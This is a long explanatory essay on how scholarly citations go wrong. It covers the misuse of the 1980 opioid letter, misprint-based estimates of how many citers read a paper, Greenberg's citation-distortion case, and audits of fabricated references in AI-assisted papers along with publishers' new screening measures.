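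The count could also understate the letter's influence, because it would miss any use of the letter by sales representatives. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched documents that companies had disclosed in litigation. They found a template letter that Purdue sent to its sales force for answering doctors who worried about addiction. The template cited Porter and Jick and misdescribed how long the patients had been treated. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021), which draws on the journalist Sam Quinones's history of the epidemic, describes Purdue repeatedly implying that the hospital result also applied to people with take-home prescriptions. Jick said in a WNYC interview, *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis*, that no company had ever talked to him about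 the letter and that he would not have published it had he known what would follow.

Purdue's salespeople could have claimed that addiction was rare even without the 1980 letter, because the company had other sources to cite. Gupta and colleagues found 15 scientific articles that industry documents used to support five inaccurate claims, and Porter and Jick's letter was one of five articles behind the claim that opioids are rarely addictive. Another was a survey of burn units by Perry and Heidrich. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* describes it as finding no addiction among 10,000 burn patients, and names it with the 1980 letter as the basis for Purdue's claim that the risk was below 1%. But Perry and Heidrich sent questionnaires to burn-unit staff rather than examining patients. They received 181 replies and estimated that the respondents had treated at least 10,000 patients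 between them. Of the respondents, 12% knew of a patient who had become a drug abuser after receiving narcotics for pain, though nearly all of those patients had abused drugs before.

Comparing places is a better way to look for causes than counting citations. Some US states required doctors to write prescriptions for strong opioids on triplicate forms, and Purdue's survey research suggested that the forms discouraged prescribing. Doctors in every state could read the same journals, so differences between states with the forms and those without are unlikely to come from the medical literature. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* cites work in which Alpert and colleagues conclude that OxyContin's introduction and marketing played a leading role in the growth of overdose deaths. That work doesn't measure what the letter added to the marketing.

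Other accounts blame medical institutions and regulation as well as the companies. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* recounts that two American pain societies issued a consensus statement in 1996 that opioids should have a role in treating chronic non-cancer pain, and that many states then removed sanctions for long-term, high-dose prescribing. *Pills and the damage done* adds the campaign to make pain a "fifth vital sign" that staff should check routinely, and seminars at which supposedly independent experts urged doctors to prescribe more. Looking beyond medicine, the economists Case and Deaton linked poor living conditions to "deaths of despair". According to *Prescription opioids and economic hardship in France*, research on economic hardship and opioid use has had mixed results, especially on which causes which.

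Court cases have focused on what drug companies did. In 2007 OxyContin's manufacturer and three senior executives pleaded guilty to federal charges of misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* reports that drug companies have since faced more than $50 billion in settlements, but a settlement is not a court's finding about what caused the epidemic. An Oklahoma court ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 2021.

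Leung and colleagues' cautious claim that the citations contributed is therefore plausible. The evidence for it comes mainly from the sales documents, and nobody has shown how much the citations contributed.

### After the journal's note

In 2017 the journal added an editor's note to the 1980 letter, warning readers that others had "heavily and uncritically" cited it. Becker and Fiellin called the move unprecedented. The note did not correct the letter's figures, which were not the problem. Writers who take the reference from another article without opening the letter will not see the note.

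Peer reviewers may not catch the error either. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six computing conferences and found that none specified how to assess whether a citation supports its claim. The 12 reviewers interviewed for the study checked citations selectively and treated this as a low priority.

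Fang and colleagues report that the letter had more than 1,700 citations on Google Scholar by September 2026. The increase from the 608 that Leung and colleagues counted doesn't measure growth in miscitation, because databases cover different publications and many recent authors cite the letter as history. *Opioid Consumption After Upper Extremity Surgery*, for example, gives the letter's result with its hospital setting and presents the letter as one of the publications that played down the risk of addiction.

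Other sources still misreport the letter. *The opioid epidemic*, a review published in November 2017, after the editor's note, reported that only four of the 11,882 patients had a well-documented addiction "after leaving the hospital", but the study did not follow patients after they left. Some news reports about the letter's misuse also contained mistakes. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* gave the number of patients who took the drugs as nearly 40,000, which was the number monitored. Business Insider's *This one-paragraph letter may have launched the opioid epidemic* reproduced the text but left out the word "no", so in its version the four addicted patients "had a history of addiction".

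Writers have also misreported the 2017 analysis. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* gives the number of uncritical or incorrect citations as 409 instead of 439, and says they used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare with long-term therapy. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* gives the right number but describes the citations in the same way. The 439 articles had cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, whether for a day or for years. Leung and colleagues contributed to the confusion by mentioning long-term therapy in their conclusion without giving a separate count for it. They believed that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis, but *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain*, a 2025 review, states as fact that Porter and Jick's "brief opinion paper" was a significant catalyst.

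## How unread citations spread: copied misprints and a claim about muscle disease

An author can copy a reference from another article's list without opening the work it names, and the reference will look the same as if the author had read the work. But if one author types a wrong page number and dozens of later authors give the same wrong number, most of them probably copied it. *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) used repeated misprints to estimate that about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it.

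### Estimating readers from misprints

Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations in a large database by late 2002. Of those citations, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year. These 196 contained only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Someone must have introduced each of the 45 misprints, and the other 151 were repeats. If everyone who introduced a misprint had read the paper and everyone who repeated one had not, the share of readers, R, is the number of distinct misprints, D, divided by the total, T:

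R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 = 0.23

Probably not everyone who introduced a misprint had read the paper, because people also make typing mistakes when they copy a reference. But the same ratio follows from a weaker assumption, that authors copy a misprinted reference as readily as a correct one. Each new misprint led to an average of 151/45, or about 3.4, copies, including copies of copies. If each reference taken from the original paper also led to 3.4 copies, then one reference in every 4.4 came from the original, which is the same 23%.

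Two corrections lower the estimate. An author who copies a reference may add a new misprint, and then the copying doesn't show up as a repeat. With N = 4,301 citations in all, the corrected formula is:

R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D) = 0.23 × 4,105 / 4,256 = 0.22

This formula assumes that misprints already made up a steady share of all citations. But the first reference to a paper is normally correct and misprints take time to spread, so producing 151 repeats took more copying than the formula implies. Correcting for this lowers R to 0.17.

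In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) applied the method to 12 high-profile physics papers and got values of R from 11% to 58%. The spread may be due to chance, since their simulations showed that the data were consistent with a single value of 20% for all 12. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists. This conclusion seems too broad, because the method only works for very famous papers, since misprints are rare. The fewer citations a paper has, the more likely a new citer is to find the paper itself. In their own model, about four of the ten people who cite a paper with ten citations have read it, and the average share of citers who have read the paper is about 33% for the journal *Physical Review D*.

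Authors can also repeat a misprint without copying it from someone else. The 2003 paper dismisses coincidence on the assumption that one wrong digit in a four-digit page number allows 10,000 misprints. The correct number is 36, because each of the four digits can be wrong in nine ways. Coincidence is still a poor explanation. In their later account, Simkin and Roychowdhury assume that a likely misprint has a one in 50 chance of occurring, which predicts about four appearances among 196 misprints, far fewer than the actual 78.

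Authors' repeats of their own mistakes matter more. When the researchers removed 39 repeats from papers that shared an author, T fell to 157 and the simple ratio rose from 23% to 29%. The database also contained mistakes. When the researchers looked up 88 supposedly misprinted citations in the original articles, 16 were correct. They treat this as noise, but a repeated database error would look like copying and make R too low.

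### Whether copying means not reading

The main objection to the estimate is that an author who copied a reference may still have read the work. A physicist could read a paper in the library, go back to the office and copy the citation from a colleague's reference list.

Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much work as typing it from the original, so someone with the original at hand had little reason to copy. They added that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably notice the misprint. This is a good argument about people who found the paper through the reference, but many physicists would already have known a celebrated paper. In 2011 they conceded that non-reading "cannot be rigorously proved" and appealed to Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation.

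Their definition of a reader causes errors in the other direction, because it includes anyone who took the details from a trusted source, such as a well-kept database, even if they never opened the paper. So R is best understood as the share of citers who got the reference from the original or a trusted source. The share who read the paper could be higher or lower.

Copied wording is better evidence that a source went unread than copied page numbers are. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage from a book by Ortega. Two sociologists, Cole and Cole, had quoted the passage with three distortions. Seven later papers cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three distortions. An author who had Ortega's book open would have seen the correct wording. Seven papers is a very small sample, though.

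### A commentary cited for the opposite of what it argued

Anyone who reads a critical article should notice that it is critical. In 2010 Andreas Stang published a commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, a checklist for rating the quality of observational studies, and called the scale "inacceptable" for rating studies in reviews that pool them. In *Case study in major quotation errors* (2018), Stang, Jonas and Poole examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,250 articles that had cited the commentary by December 2016. Of the 96 systematic reviews in the sample, 94 (98%) cited the commentary as if it supported using the scale, and one other cited it as both support and criticism.

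Stang and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of these authors had apparently not read the commentary. Their evidence is stronger than a repeated misprint, because someone who had read the commentary could still copy a misprinted page number but would hardly mistake a rejection for an endorsement. All 94 citations would pass a check that the commentary exists, and also a check that it is on topic.

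The mistake was unusually easy to make because the scale's developers had described it only on a web page, so authors who wanted a published reference found the commentary instead. The commentary had no abstract, and its entry in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, showed little more than a title beginning "Critical evaluation of the Newcastle-Ottawa scale". An author in a hurry could take that for a study validating the scale. Eighteen of the 94 reviews cited a second source in support of the scale, but only nine of those cited the developers' own report, and one cited an article published at least a decade before the scale appeared.

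It is less clear how much the authors copied the error from one another. By October 2017, 1,856 articles had cited the commentary. These articles cited one another 486 times, so at least 1,370 of them cited none of the others. Their authors either made the mistake on their own or copied it from an article they did not cite. Stang and colleagues suspect that a few much-cited articles helped spread the error, but they checked only those articles for accuracy, not the ones that cited them.

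### Beta amyloid in muscle

Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. By 2007, at least 200 journal articles had stated, as likely or established fact, that muscle fibres also produce it in patients with sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg (2009) investigated the basis for this claim in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*.

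Greenberg, a neurologist in Boston, searched PubMed and found 242 papers with statements about whether beta amyloid and related molecules are abnormally present in these patients' muscle. He recorded the 675 citations the papers gave for those statements and classified each as supporting the belief, neutral or critical of it. He also separated papers with their own data on patients' muscle from reviews, experiments on cells or animals, and everything else. A colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers, including all those with data.

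Only ten of the papers had data that bore on the claim.

| | Supporting the belief | Weakening or refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with data | 4 | 6 |
| Citations to those papers | about 201 | about 13 |
| All citations, by what the citing sentence said | 636 | 21 |
| Chains of citations | 220,553 | 28 |

The four supportive papers received about 50 citations each, and the six critical ones about two each. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. Quality does not explain the gap. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none said how many muscle fibres were affected. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. Of these patients, 28 had no affected fibres and the other seven had at most five, whereas a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres.

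The laboratory that published the four supportive papers also published two of the critical ones, and other authors ignored those too, so a preference for a well-known laboratory does not fully explain the citations either. The laboratory's own researchers never cited one of those two critical papers again, although they cited other papers with data on beta amyloid 104 times.

A support check would miss citation bias. An author can cite and describe a supportive paper accurately while leaving out the six that found something else. If every author does this, every citation may pass the check, but readers will still get a false picture of the evidence.

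Some papers misreported what they cited, which Greenberg calls *citation diversion*. One paper had found none of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations became part of 7,848 chains of citations supporting the claim.

The number of chains grew so quickly because of *amplification*, Greenberg's term for spreading a claim by citing papers that have no data on it. If ten articles cite a review and the review cites four papers with data, there are 40 chains through the review, but still only four papers with data. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive chains 777-fold. Four reviews by a single research group were part of 95% of the chains. The total of 220,553 chains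 therefore mainly reflects the shape of the network, and 636 citations against 21 is a better measure of how one-sided the citing was.

Authors also turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it, which Greenberg calls *citation transmutation*. One of the supportive papers had suggested that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before the holes that form in damaged fibres. Some version of this claim about timing appeared in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations. Nine of those were what Greenberg calls *dead end citations*, because the cited papers did not discuss timing. Seven papers also cited conference abstracts as if they were full articles, which made claims look peer-reviewed when nobody had published their methods and data.

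The same habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg requested 27 funded proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight contained citation bias or one of the forms of invented fact, and some used an invented fact to justify the proposed work. The nine were probably the most relevant proposals, so they are weak evidence about grant applications in general.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim about beta amyloid is true. He also chose the case and did most of the classifying himself, and readers can disagree about whether a sentence supports a claim. His study shows in detail how a belief can become stronger than its evidence justifies, but it does not estimate how often that happens.

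### Similar patterns in other fields

Sanz-Martín, Pitt and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Flawed citation practices facilitates the unsubstantiated perception of a global trend*, which traced the belief that jellyfish are increasing worldwide through 159 papers published before anyone had done a global analysis. They judged 48.9% of the citations inappropriate, though their abstract gives this figure as the share of publications. The most cited paper was a balanced 2001 review with examples of both increases and decreases, but its title was a question about whether populations were increasing globally. Of its 54 citations, 85% were inappropriate, mostly because they mentioned only the increases.

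The 48.9% is not comparable with the error rates from medical journals, because it includes citations that were accurate but selective. The belief about jellyfish may also be right. Two global analyses eventually appeared, and they reached opposite conclusions. One found evidence of increases in 62% of the marine ecosystems it covered, and the other in 30% of long-term records.

Citation bias can be much milder than in Greenberg's case. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that papers finding harm from this chemical, used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers finding none. At the other extreme, *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of lung surgery for patients whose bowel cancer had spread. The studies cited one another heavily, but a paper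 questioning whether the surgery works was cited only twice.

All of this can happen without bad faith. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop recalls that she regularly cited three twin studies in her talks that showed a strong genetic influence on children's language disorders. For a year or two she failed to mention a fourth study with very different results, although she had worked with its authors and knew the findings well. She noticed the omission only when she checked the literature for a review.

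### Empty citations

A citation is empty if it points to a review that only repeats a claim. Citing a review isn't always empty, since some reviews pool data or reach new conclusions. Harzing's *Are referencing errors undermining our scholarship and credibility?* (2016) lists 12 rules for referencing, including avoiding empty references and not copying other people's references.

The best-known rate of inappropriate citation comes from marine biology. In *One in four citations in marine biology papers is inappropriate*, Todd, Guest and colleagues (2010) picked one random citation from each of 198 papers and read the source. They found clear support for 75.8% of the claims, ambiguous support for 10.6% and no support for 6.0%, and classed the remaining 7.6% of citations as "empty". An earlier ecology study by Todd and other colleagues, which RealKM (2016) summarises, had a similar result, and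 Wakeling and colleagues list several more studies.

| Field | Empty citations |
|---|---|
| Marine biology | 7.6% |
| Ecology, 2007 study | 5.6% |
| Ecology, 2013 study | 8.8% |
| Physical geography | 4.2% |
| Polar research, articles from 2018–19 | 9.2% |
| Polar research, articles from 1980–2019 | 2.6% |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. The marine biology rate comes from 15 empty citations, so the true figure could be between about 4% and 12%. Wakeling and colleagues think the two polar rates suggest a growing problem, but those rates are based on a total of ten empty citations, and the recent sample came from a wider set of journals.

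Wakeling and colleagues suggest that an empty citation is less serious than one whose source contradicts the claim. That is reasonable for a single citation, because a reader can usually find the evidence by following one more reference. But when many authors make empty citations, each one adds to the claim's apparent support without adding any data, which is largely how Greenberg's amplification works.

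### The telephone effect

In *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025) tested whether scientific claims change when authors rely on other papers' accounts of them, much as a whispered message changes in the children's game of telephone.

The researchers started with the full text of about 42 million papers. A program picked out background sentences that ended with a reference to a single source, then found the sentences in each source that stated results or conclusions. A model trained on scientific claims compared the sentences and scored each pair from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). Authors seldom say which sentence of a source they have in mind, so the researchers kept the best match. This gave about 13 million pairs, most of which scored around 3.5. Scores were higher when authors cited their own work, as one would expect if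 the score reflects how well they know the source.

For the telephone test, the researchers compared about 50,000 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year and cited the same claim from the same original. One also cited an intermediary, a third paper that cited the original. The papers that cited an intermediary scored 0.06 lower on average, and their scores tended to be lower when the intermediary's own score was low.

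A drop of 0.06 is 1.5% of the scoring range. The average doesn't show how the drop was distributed. Nearly every citation might have become slightly looser, or 3% of them might have lost two points while the rest stayed the same. The second would be much more worrying.

Chen and colleagues call the design quasi-causal because nobody assigned authors to cite an intermediary. Authors who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways that matching by field and year cannot remove, for example by writing longer surveys that compress each source more. The intermediary's score and the later paper's score could also be linked because some claims are hard to paraphrase closely, so every paper that cites them will tend to score low.

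The true effect could also be larger than 0.06. An author may take a claim from an intermediary and cite only the original. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* calls this an invisible triangular citation. Such an author would count in the telephone test as having gone straight to the source, which would narrow the measured gap between the groups.

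A similarity score also cannot show whether a citation is wrong, and Chen and colleagues say that theirs does not correspond directly to miscitation. In one of their examples, the source reports that exposing a fetus to music and its mother's speech is "associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours, while the citing sentence says the study showed that such exposure "might prevent" autistic traits. The pair scores 4.147 out of 5, although the citing sentence suggests a cause where the source reports an association. Similarly, a sentence that copied the 1980 opioid letter almost word for word but left out the hospital setting could score higher than a fair summary in different words.

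### What a later reviewer sees

Suppose a reviewer in 2007 checked a sentence saying that beta amyloid builds up in the muscle of patients with inclusion body myositis. The reference would be real and on topic, and the cited paper would probably say the same thing. A quick search would turn up many other articles that made the same claim. The reviewer could easily treat the reference and the other articles as two separate reasons to believe the claim, even though most of those articles relied on the same few papers.

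Agreement is strong evidence only if the people who agree have checked for themselves. If each laboratory is twice as likely to report a finding when it is true as when it is false, independent reports from ten laboratories multiply the odds that it is true by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one laboratory reports it and nine papers repeat the report, the odds only double, even though a list of the ten references looks the same in both cases.

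High citation counts have the same weakness. Of about 18,500 papers published in *Physical Review D* between 1975 and 1994, 44 had at least 500 citations. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, every paper is equally good, and each author cites a few papers at random and copies some of their references. Papers that already have citations therefore get more, and the model also predicts about 44 papers with at least 500. This shows that a paper can become famous without many people having judged it on its merits. It does not prove that the 44 papers became famous through copying, because the model's settings were chosen to fit the data.

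Greenberg notes that authors often repeat claims because they trust their colleagues' expert opinion, and that many widely held beliefs in medicine rest on sound data. A reviewer therefore cannot tell whether a claim is well founded from how many papers agree with it. The reviewer has to trace the claim to the papers with data, then search for others that the citing authors left out. The reviews of inclusion body myositis would not have helped in that search, because none of them mentioned the critical results.

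## Invented references in AI-assisted papers, and the screening that followed

Unlike an author who copies a misprinted reference to a real paper, a language model that writes references from memory may cite a paper that does not exist, because it assembles plausible authors, titles and journals instead of looking them up. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The models invented between 14% and 95% of the references they gave. These rates are for raw model output, and the share of invented references in finished papers is far lower.

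### Counting references that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in stages:

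1. An index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked for the rest in Google Scholar and called whatever they still could not find "unmatched".

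Some references went unmatched even before ChatGPT appeared, because of formatting problems or because the databases lacked the work. That rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues took the earlier rate as the level of ordinary error and attributed the excess to fabrication. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimated fabricated references = (u − u₀) × N

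Here N is the number of references, u is the share now unmatched, and u₀ is the share that was unmatched before language models.

Suppose a month's papers contain a million references, of which 9,000 are unmatched, and the old rate predicts 5,000. The estimate is then 4,000 fabricated references, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones they are. An editor who picked an unmatched reference at random would have a 44% chance of finding a fabrication. The method can therefore estimate the size of the problem, but it gives no grounds for accusing a particular author.

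The estimate also assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. They may have risen, because databases take time to add new papers and real references to recent work could go unmatched. The researchers did find more excess references in fields and papers with stronger signs of AI writing. This supports their explanation, although the fields that took up AI fastest may also cite the newest work. The estimate could also be too low, because the Google Scholar step accepts a title that several papers have cited, so a fabricated reference that other authors copied would count as real.

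| Source | Mostly contains | Excess per 100 references, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science and law | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27 | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four sources gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Their data stop in August, so they assumed that the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they worked from a 10% sample. A rounded figure of roughly 150,000 would be fairer.

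In most of the affected papers, only a small share of the references are unmatched. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. SSRN is a partial exception, with rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points. The authors tended to be inexperienced, with 27% to 73% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors, depending on the source. This may have made it harder for them to notice that a work in their field did not exist.

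### Rates per paper and rates per reference

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to identify individual fabrications in nearly 2.5 million papers that entered PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Many references in these papers carry a PubMed identifier, a number that belongs to one record in the index. A program compared the title in each of these references with the title in the matching record, and further filters removed mismatches that were only due to formatting. The team then searched four databases for the remaining titles. They counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had its title, and as a reference error if the work existed under another number.

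One study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and among papers added between the start of 2026 and mid-February it was one in 277.

The letter also reports that fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports this as a "12-fold" increase, alongside the one-in-277 figure. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose less, about sixfold from 2023 to 2025, or about tenfold if early 2026 is the end point. The problem looks much smaller per reference, since the 4,046 fabrications are about one in 24,000 of the 97.1 million references checked.

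Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive is far higher. Papers in their sample had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means about 14 fabricated references per 100 papers in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found about 0.5 per 100 papers a few months later.

The identifiers probably explain much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues checked only the 77% of references that had one. They say the rest were mostly websites, books and similar material. But an invented paper has no PubMed record, so a reference to it will have an identifier only if somebody attached one from another work. The excluded references therefore probably included many fabrications. Practical Neurology lists that exclusion among the audit's limitations, and adds that the validation showed that 91% of the references the system reported as fabricated really were, but did not estimate how many fabrications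 it missed. The Lancet figures are best read as a firm minimum, and Zhao and colleagues' as a less certain estimate of the total.

Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe another audit, by *Nature*'s news team and Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software. The software ranked about 4,000 publications by how suspicious they looked, and the journalists checked the top 100 by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. They did not check the other 3,900 or so by hand, so 65 is a minimum for the whole set.

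| Audit | Papers | Share with at least one bad reference |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical articles, 2023 | 0.04% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical articles, 2025 | 0.22% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical articles, early 2026 | 0.36% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Works from five large publishers, 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–24 | 0.89% |
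| Xu and colleagues | The same conferences, 2025 | 1.61% |

The rate in the conference papers was already 0.89% before 2025, partly because Xu and colleagues also counted real works with badly garbled titles. One wrong title for a real machine-learning paper appeared in 16 papers. It matched the output of a conference website's "cite" button, so the authors may have copied it rather than invented it.

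AI can also corrupt a real reference. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, found that a paper in a dental journal cited him for an article he did not recognise. The article's title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and gave an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the reference, and that the team had independently verified all such suggestions but this one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference to cite the preprint. The correction identifies the intended work but does not show whether that work supports the sentence citing it.

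### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's volunteer moderators reject some submissions before they appear. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that fabricated references were several times as common in them as in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation. This isn't the failure rate of a reference check, because arXiv did not design its moderation to audit reference lists. The moderators caught about a fifth of the fabrications while looking for other faults.

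The researchers also found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. The sample leaves out preprints that no journal accepted, including any rejected over their references. The figure therefore shows how rarely journals remove fabricated references from papers they accept, but not how many papers they reject for containing them.

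Journals may reject many manuscripts with fabricated references. Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many potentially problematic citations in submissions as in published work. He has a product to sell, and submissions to a few pilot programmes may not be typical. Still, his account fits the 85.3%, because journals could reject most of the worst manuscripts and still miss nearly every fabricated reference in the rest.

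According to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the Lancet audit, publishers had at the time taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. In one of the papers the team examined, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

### What reviewers check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers and report that 76.7% of reviewers do not thoroughly check references, but only 30 people answered that question. Seven said they check the reference list carefully, 18 skim it and five don't look at it. Given sampling error alone, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

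When the 30 reviewers look at references, they mostly check whether important work is missing. Only ten said they check whether the cited papers exist, and two frequently click on an identifier to find out. The recorded answers did not include whether a source supports the claim, so the 76.7% doesn't measure how often reviewers check that.

Authors described themselves as more careful. Of the 84 who answered, 48 said they always check that a cited paper contains the claim they attribute to it. But 38 of the 84 said they would cite a paper based on its title or abstract if they could not get the full text, and 13 of 75 AI users had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading all of it. Xu and colleagues warn that people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

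Fang and colleagues ran a larger survey that does cover support. Their 203 respondents had reviewing experience and had published in 2026 at CHI or AAAI, leading conferences on human–computer interaction and AI. Respondents rated how thoroughly they verify seven kinds of citation to unfamiliar work, from "I do not verify them" to "almost all cases". They also rated how strongly they agreed that they put significant effort into making sure the arguments those citations support are correct.

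Fang and colleagues analysed the answers with a model for ordered categories. Leaving out the terms for reviewers' field, region and so on, it is:

log [P(Y > k) / P(Y ≤ k)] = β + u − θₖ

Y is the answer on the five-point scale, u is the reviewer's general tendency to give high answers, and θₖ is the threshold between answer k and the next one up. The coefficient β is the difference in log odds of a higher answer between one kind of citation and background citations, so e^β is the odds ratio. For coverage, β was 1.27 for citations of a method, so their odds of a higher answer were about 3.6 times those for background citations.

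| Kind of citation | Odds ratio for coverage | Odds ratio for effort |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 1 |
| Method the paper uses | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Work used for comparison | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Theory the paper uses | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Other relevant work | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Work the paper criticises | 1.3 (not significant) | 1.7 |
| Other data | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.3 (not significant) |

It makes sense to concentrate on methods, because an error there can undermine a paper's results, but this leaves background citations among the least checked. Yet when Wakeling and colleagues surveyed cited authors, those authors found oversimplification more often in background citations than in citations for a method.

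Reviewers get little guidance on checking citations. The six conferences whose guidelines Fang and colleagues read do not explain how to judge whether a source supports a claim, and they seldom ask reviewers to open one. Only the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) encourages reviewers to look up cited work, and it does not say which citations or how many. Of the 188 survey respondents who read reviewer guidelines, 95 had never seen citation checking mentioned and only 14 had seen detailed instructions. Those who read guidelines more closely also reported checking more citations, with the odds of a higher answer about 1.5 times as great for each step up the scale of how closely they read. Conscientious people probably do more of both, so this does not show that better guidelines would produce more checking.

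Time was the most common obstacle, named by 87.7% of respondents. The average CHI paper now has more than 80 citations, so spending even five minutes checking each one would take nearly seven hours. Finding the relevant passage in the source came second, at 63.1%. When Fang and colleagues asked what tools would help, 35.5% wanted one that finds that passage, and 18.7% wanted help judging whether the claim reflects the source faithfully. Only 7.4% asked for a check that the source exists.

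These answers are self-reported. Fewer than one in 20 of the people invited replied, and those who did may well care more about citations than most reviewers.

### What the new screens test

Publishers were already reacting to invented references in 2023. Retraction Watch's *Publisher blacklists authors after preprint cites made-up studies* (2023) reports that after one such case, Preprints.org said that it would review its screening and that references might need closer inspection. By 2026, several publishers and conferences had automated part of their reference screening.

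| Who | What the measure tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Existence, and other signs of unchecked AI output | One-year ban |
| ICLR 2026 | Existence | Rejection, after a manual check |
| IOP Publishing | Existence, relevance and retraction | Screening of submissions to all its own journals |
| Frontiers | Existence, relevance and retraction | A flag at submission |
| Springer Nature | Existence | Withdrawal of the submission |
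| Sage, Taylor & Francis | Existence | Rejection or a request for revision |

None of these measures checks whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. IOP uses Grounded AI's software, and Frontiers has built its own. Besides checking that references exist, both tools flag irrelevant and retracted works.

ICLR used a tool from the company GPTZero to screen more than 700,000 citations, and the tool flagged 9,000 for people to check. The flagged citations came from about 1,000 papers, and the organisers rejected the manuscripts in which they confirmed a fabricated reference.

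Individual editors can be stricter than their publishers. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal at Taylor & Francis, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She bars the authors from resubmitting the work. She uses plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks them herself.

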